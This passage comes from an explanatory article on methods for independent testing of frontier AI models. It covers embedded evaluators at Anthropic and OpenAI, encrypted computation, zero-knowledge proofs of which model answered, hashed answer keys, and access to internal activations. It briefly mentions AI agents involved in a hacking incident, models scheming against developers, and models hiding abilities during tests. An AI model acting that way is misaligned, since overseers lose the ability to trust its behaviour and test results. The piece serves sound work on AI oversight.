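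The first results show how much those redactions can matter. METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which no set of test prompts could measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

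In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they still have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

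OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements with these assessors fall short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive.

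Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

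Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

On-site work does little to protect secret prompts. OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure that Transluce uses, so a private benchmark run on them would be about as exposed as one sent through an API. Working on site does give evaluators access to records and people. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging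 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development.

But a company can also limit what on-site evaluators investigate. According to MINT Research, METR's outside review of the Hugging Face incident involved six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which Apollo considers the most important part.

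On-site access could also help with the pilot's largest weakness, which is that AVERI could not read the Gemini code. An evaluator working inside Google could review that code as a neutral party.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To test Gemini this way, AVERI would encrypt its prompts, Google would run the model on the ciphertext, and AVERI would decrypt the answers. Google would never have the key, and the weights would stay on its machines.

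In a toy version, the evaluator chooses a secret number, 1,001, and hides each small number by adding a random multiple of it. The number 7 becomes 7 + 58 × 1,001 = 58,065, and 4 becomes 4 + 23 × 1,001 = 23,027. The model owner has two secret weights, 3 and 2, and calculates

3 × 58,065 + 2 × 23,027 = 220,249

The evaluator divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 29, which is 3 × 7 + 2 × 4. The owner has computed the right answer without learning 7, 4 or 29.

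The toy scheme is easy to break, because anyone who guesses that the first number is 7 can subtract it and get a multiple of the secret. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to every ciphertext. The errors grow with each calculation and would eventually make the answer unreadable, so the computer must keep refreshing the ciphertexts, which is slow. The schemes best suited to large arrays of numbers can only add and multiply, so programmers have to approximate a model's other operations with long chains of these.

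Secure multi-party computation divides the work between parties who each hold pieces of the data that look meaningless. Suppose one party wants to hide the number 7, another wants to hide 20, and they keep only the last two digits of any sum. The first splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 07. The second splits 20 into 81 and 39, which add up to 120, or 20. One computer gets 62 and 81 and adds them to get 43. The other gets 45 and 39 and adds them to get 84. Adding 43 and 84 gives 127, or 27, which is the correct sum. Neither computer could have worked out 7 or 20 from the pieces it received.

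The computers can add hidden numbers without communicating until the end, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model multiplies hidden weights by hidden data in every layer. If a model needed 500 rounds of messages per token and each round took 50 milliseconds, the messages would take 25 seconds per token. A 300-token answer would take over two hours, even if the calculations took no time. These numbers are only illustrative, and computers in the same building could exchange messages much faster.

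Both methods provide privacy, but homomorphic encryption alone does not provide veracity, because the owner could run a smaller or more cautious model on the ciphertext and the evaluator would decrypt a plausible answer. Basic multi-party protocols are reliable only if every party follows the instructions. Stronger protocols use more computation and communication to detect a party that departs from the agreed calculation, but they can't verify that the owner entered the same weights it uses for customers.

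### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A model owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The owner then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. The evaluator can verify the answers while the weights stay private, but the owner sees the prompts, because it has to process them to create the proof.

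Proofs for language models have become much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, reports that they were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times normal inference, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

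The table adds two earlier figures from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The models and hardware differ too much for the table to measure progress.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (2025) | 8 billion | One processor core | 150 seconds per token |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026, developer's early figures) | 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second |
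| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens per second |

FlashProve is already fast enough for a benchmark. After a one-time setup of about 39 minutes, one GPU could prove a test of 1,000 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in about 2.6 hours. The evaluator would then have to download about 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend about 4.7 hours checking them, at about 17 seconds per proof. A single H100 is enough even for a model this large, because FlashProve loads the weights in segments.

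A company could prove a sample of its replies, since proving all of them would be far too expensive. Proving one reply in a thousand at 72 times the normal cost would add about 7% to its computing bill. Customers would have to choose which replies to check after receiving them, because a company that knew the choice in advance could use the committed model only for those. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, checking 300 random ones would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

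This would help establish whether customers get the model that the evaluator tested, which the enclave left open. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification gave this use considerable attention. An owner could also run the proving program inside an enclave, which would hide the prompts while the proof identified the model. The proof would still be valid even if someone had forged the enclave's attestation. But it could not show that nobody had copied the prompts, because proving that a calculation was correct does not show what else the computer did.

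FlashProve also requires some trust in software. Its developers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that its method is sound and to write a slow reference checker. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, its Lean version and the code that runs match, and that someone has to compare them by hand.

### In what sense the pilot was cryptographic

Trask and colleagues promise "cryptographic guarantees", and the pilot uses cryptography at nearly every step. AES encrypts the processor's memory, hashes identify the software, signatures authenticate the reports, and TLS protects data on the network. Nobody knows a practical way to break these without the keys.

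But the processor holds the keys and works on unencrypted prompts, so the guarantee also depends on the chip keeping them secret and the approved software behaving as expected. TEE.fail extracted keys from such processors without breaking AES. If AVERI had used homomorphic encryption, someone who took Google's server apart would have found only encrypted prompts, because the key would never have been there.

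Trask and colleagues also describe their enclave as a way to perform secure multi-party computation. The mathematical version of that technique relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve and on limits to who colludes with whom. The enclave gives the parties the same kind of result, but in the pilot they relied on Intel, NVIDIA and Google instead.

Anthropic has also used "cryptographic" loosely, writing of making its users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed" through servers that decrypt data only after proving they are trustworthy. Trask and colleagues' other description, "hardware-enforced", is more accurate for the pilot, because an attacker would start with the hardware.

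### Public questions with hidden answers

A much cheaper method is to publish the questions and hide the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed this for subjects such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary benchmark with an answer key would be a guide for attackers. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer them independently and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor, who never learns the answers, keeps only the questions on which enough hashes match and publishes them with the hashes.

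A company can then test its own model by hashing the model's answers and looking for matches. The company doesn't have to share its weights, and nobody needs an enclave. But the hashes have to match exactly, so each question needs one precise answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

The answer also has to be hard to guess. If it were "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. To discourage guessing, though not make it impossible, Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. Using a language model to pick the most likely names to try first could shorten the search.

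Hashmarks could not have replaced the pilot. AILuminate tests whether a model's answer is harmful, and a request can be answered in many harmful and harmless ways, so there is no single correct answer for a hashmark to check against. The company also sees every question, so it could train on them, and Bricman acknowledges that nothing in the method ensures honesty. Hashmarks are more useful to a company that wants to find out what its model knows than to an outsider who doubts the company's claims.

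### Reading a model's internal signals

Some safety questions are hard to answer from a model's replies alone. A model might hide an ability during a test, or it might still contain dangerous knowledge its developer tried to remove. Evaluators may therefore want to see its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. They may also want to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

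*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that deeper access to a model allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can help provide that access. It also notes that what has been implemented falls short of what is possible.

Raw activations can reveal the weights, which the owner wants to keep secret. Suppose a toy layer multiplies its two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. If the evaluator sees that inputs of 4 and 3 give 5, and that inputs of 1 and 1 give 1, the weights must be 2 and −1. Recovering the weights of a similar layer with 8,192 inputs would take 8,192 sufficiently different observations. Each token supplies one observation, so a test with 300,000 tokens of answers would supply more than enough.

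*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes to address this with an enclave, a standard interface and a controlled exit. The interface would let evaluators request analytical signals without seeing the raw weights, and the exit would limit how much information could leave.

For example, the evaluator could train a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether a model recognises a dangerous request. If the exit released only one of 256 possible scores for each answer, the scores for 1,000 answers would carry at most 8,000 bits. The raw activations of a single token in one layer, stored as 8,192 two-byte numbers, take up about 131,000 bits. The limit would protect the weights well, but it would slow exploration, because researchers often don't know in advance which signals matter.

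The proposal calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready", which seems generous when the model's owner also runs the machine, given the physical attacks on current processors. The interface exists only as a design, so no one has tested whether it limits leaks as intended. The proposal suggests starting with a small pilot facility. Until one exists, on-site work is the more realistic way to get internal signals. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal activity, will work on site at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

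The table compares the methods as an evaluator of Gemini would face them.

| Method | Can the owner read the prompts? | Can the evaluator get the weights? | What has to be trusted | Main cost | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API under contract | Yes | No | The owner's promise and its care | Negotiating terms | Any test of the model's answers |
| Work inside the company | Probably, if the evaluator uses the owner's machines | Depends on the agreement | The evaluator's discretion and the owner's openness | Months of skilled staff time | Training records, internal signals, interviews |
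| Enclave, as in the pilot | Not without tampering | No | Chip makers, Google's code and services, PySyft | Legal agreements and code review | Answers now; internal signals if someone builds the tools |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | Mathematics and the software; the owner's word on which model ran | Very heavy computing | Answers from smaller models |
| Multi-party computation | No | No | Mathematics, the software, and limits on collusion | Heavy communication | Answers from smaller models |
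| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Mathematics and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times normal computing, for FlashProve | Confirming which model answered |
| Hashmark | Yes; everyone can | No | The experts, and whoever reports the score | Very low | Questions with one obscure, exact answer |

### Audits required by law

Demand for these methods is likely to grow. According to MINT Research, Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already commit to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

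AVERI's Carly Tryens argues that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but include little guidance on how to achieve them. An enclave is one possible way to do so for tests with secret prompts. But an auditor checking whether a company follows its safety policies will also need internal records and interviews with staff, so the Illinois law may increase demand for evaluators working inside companies more than demand for enclaves.
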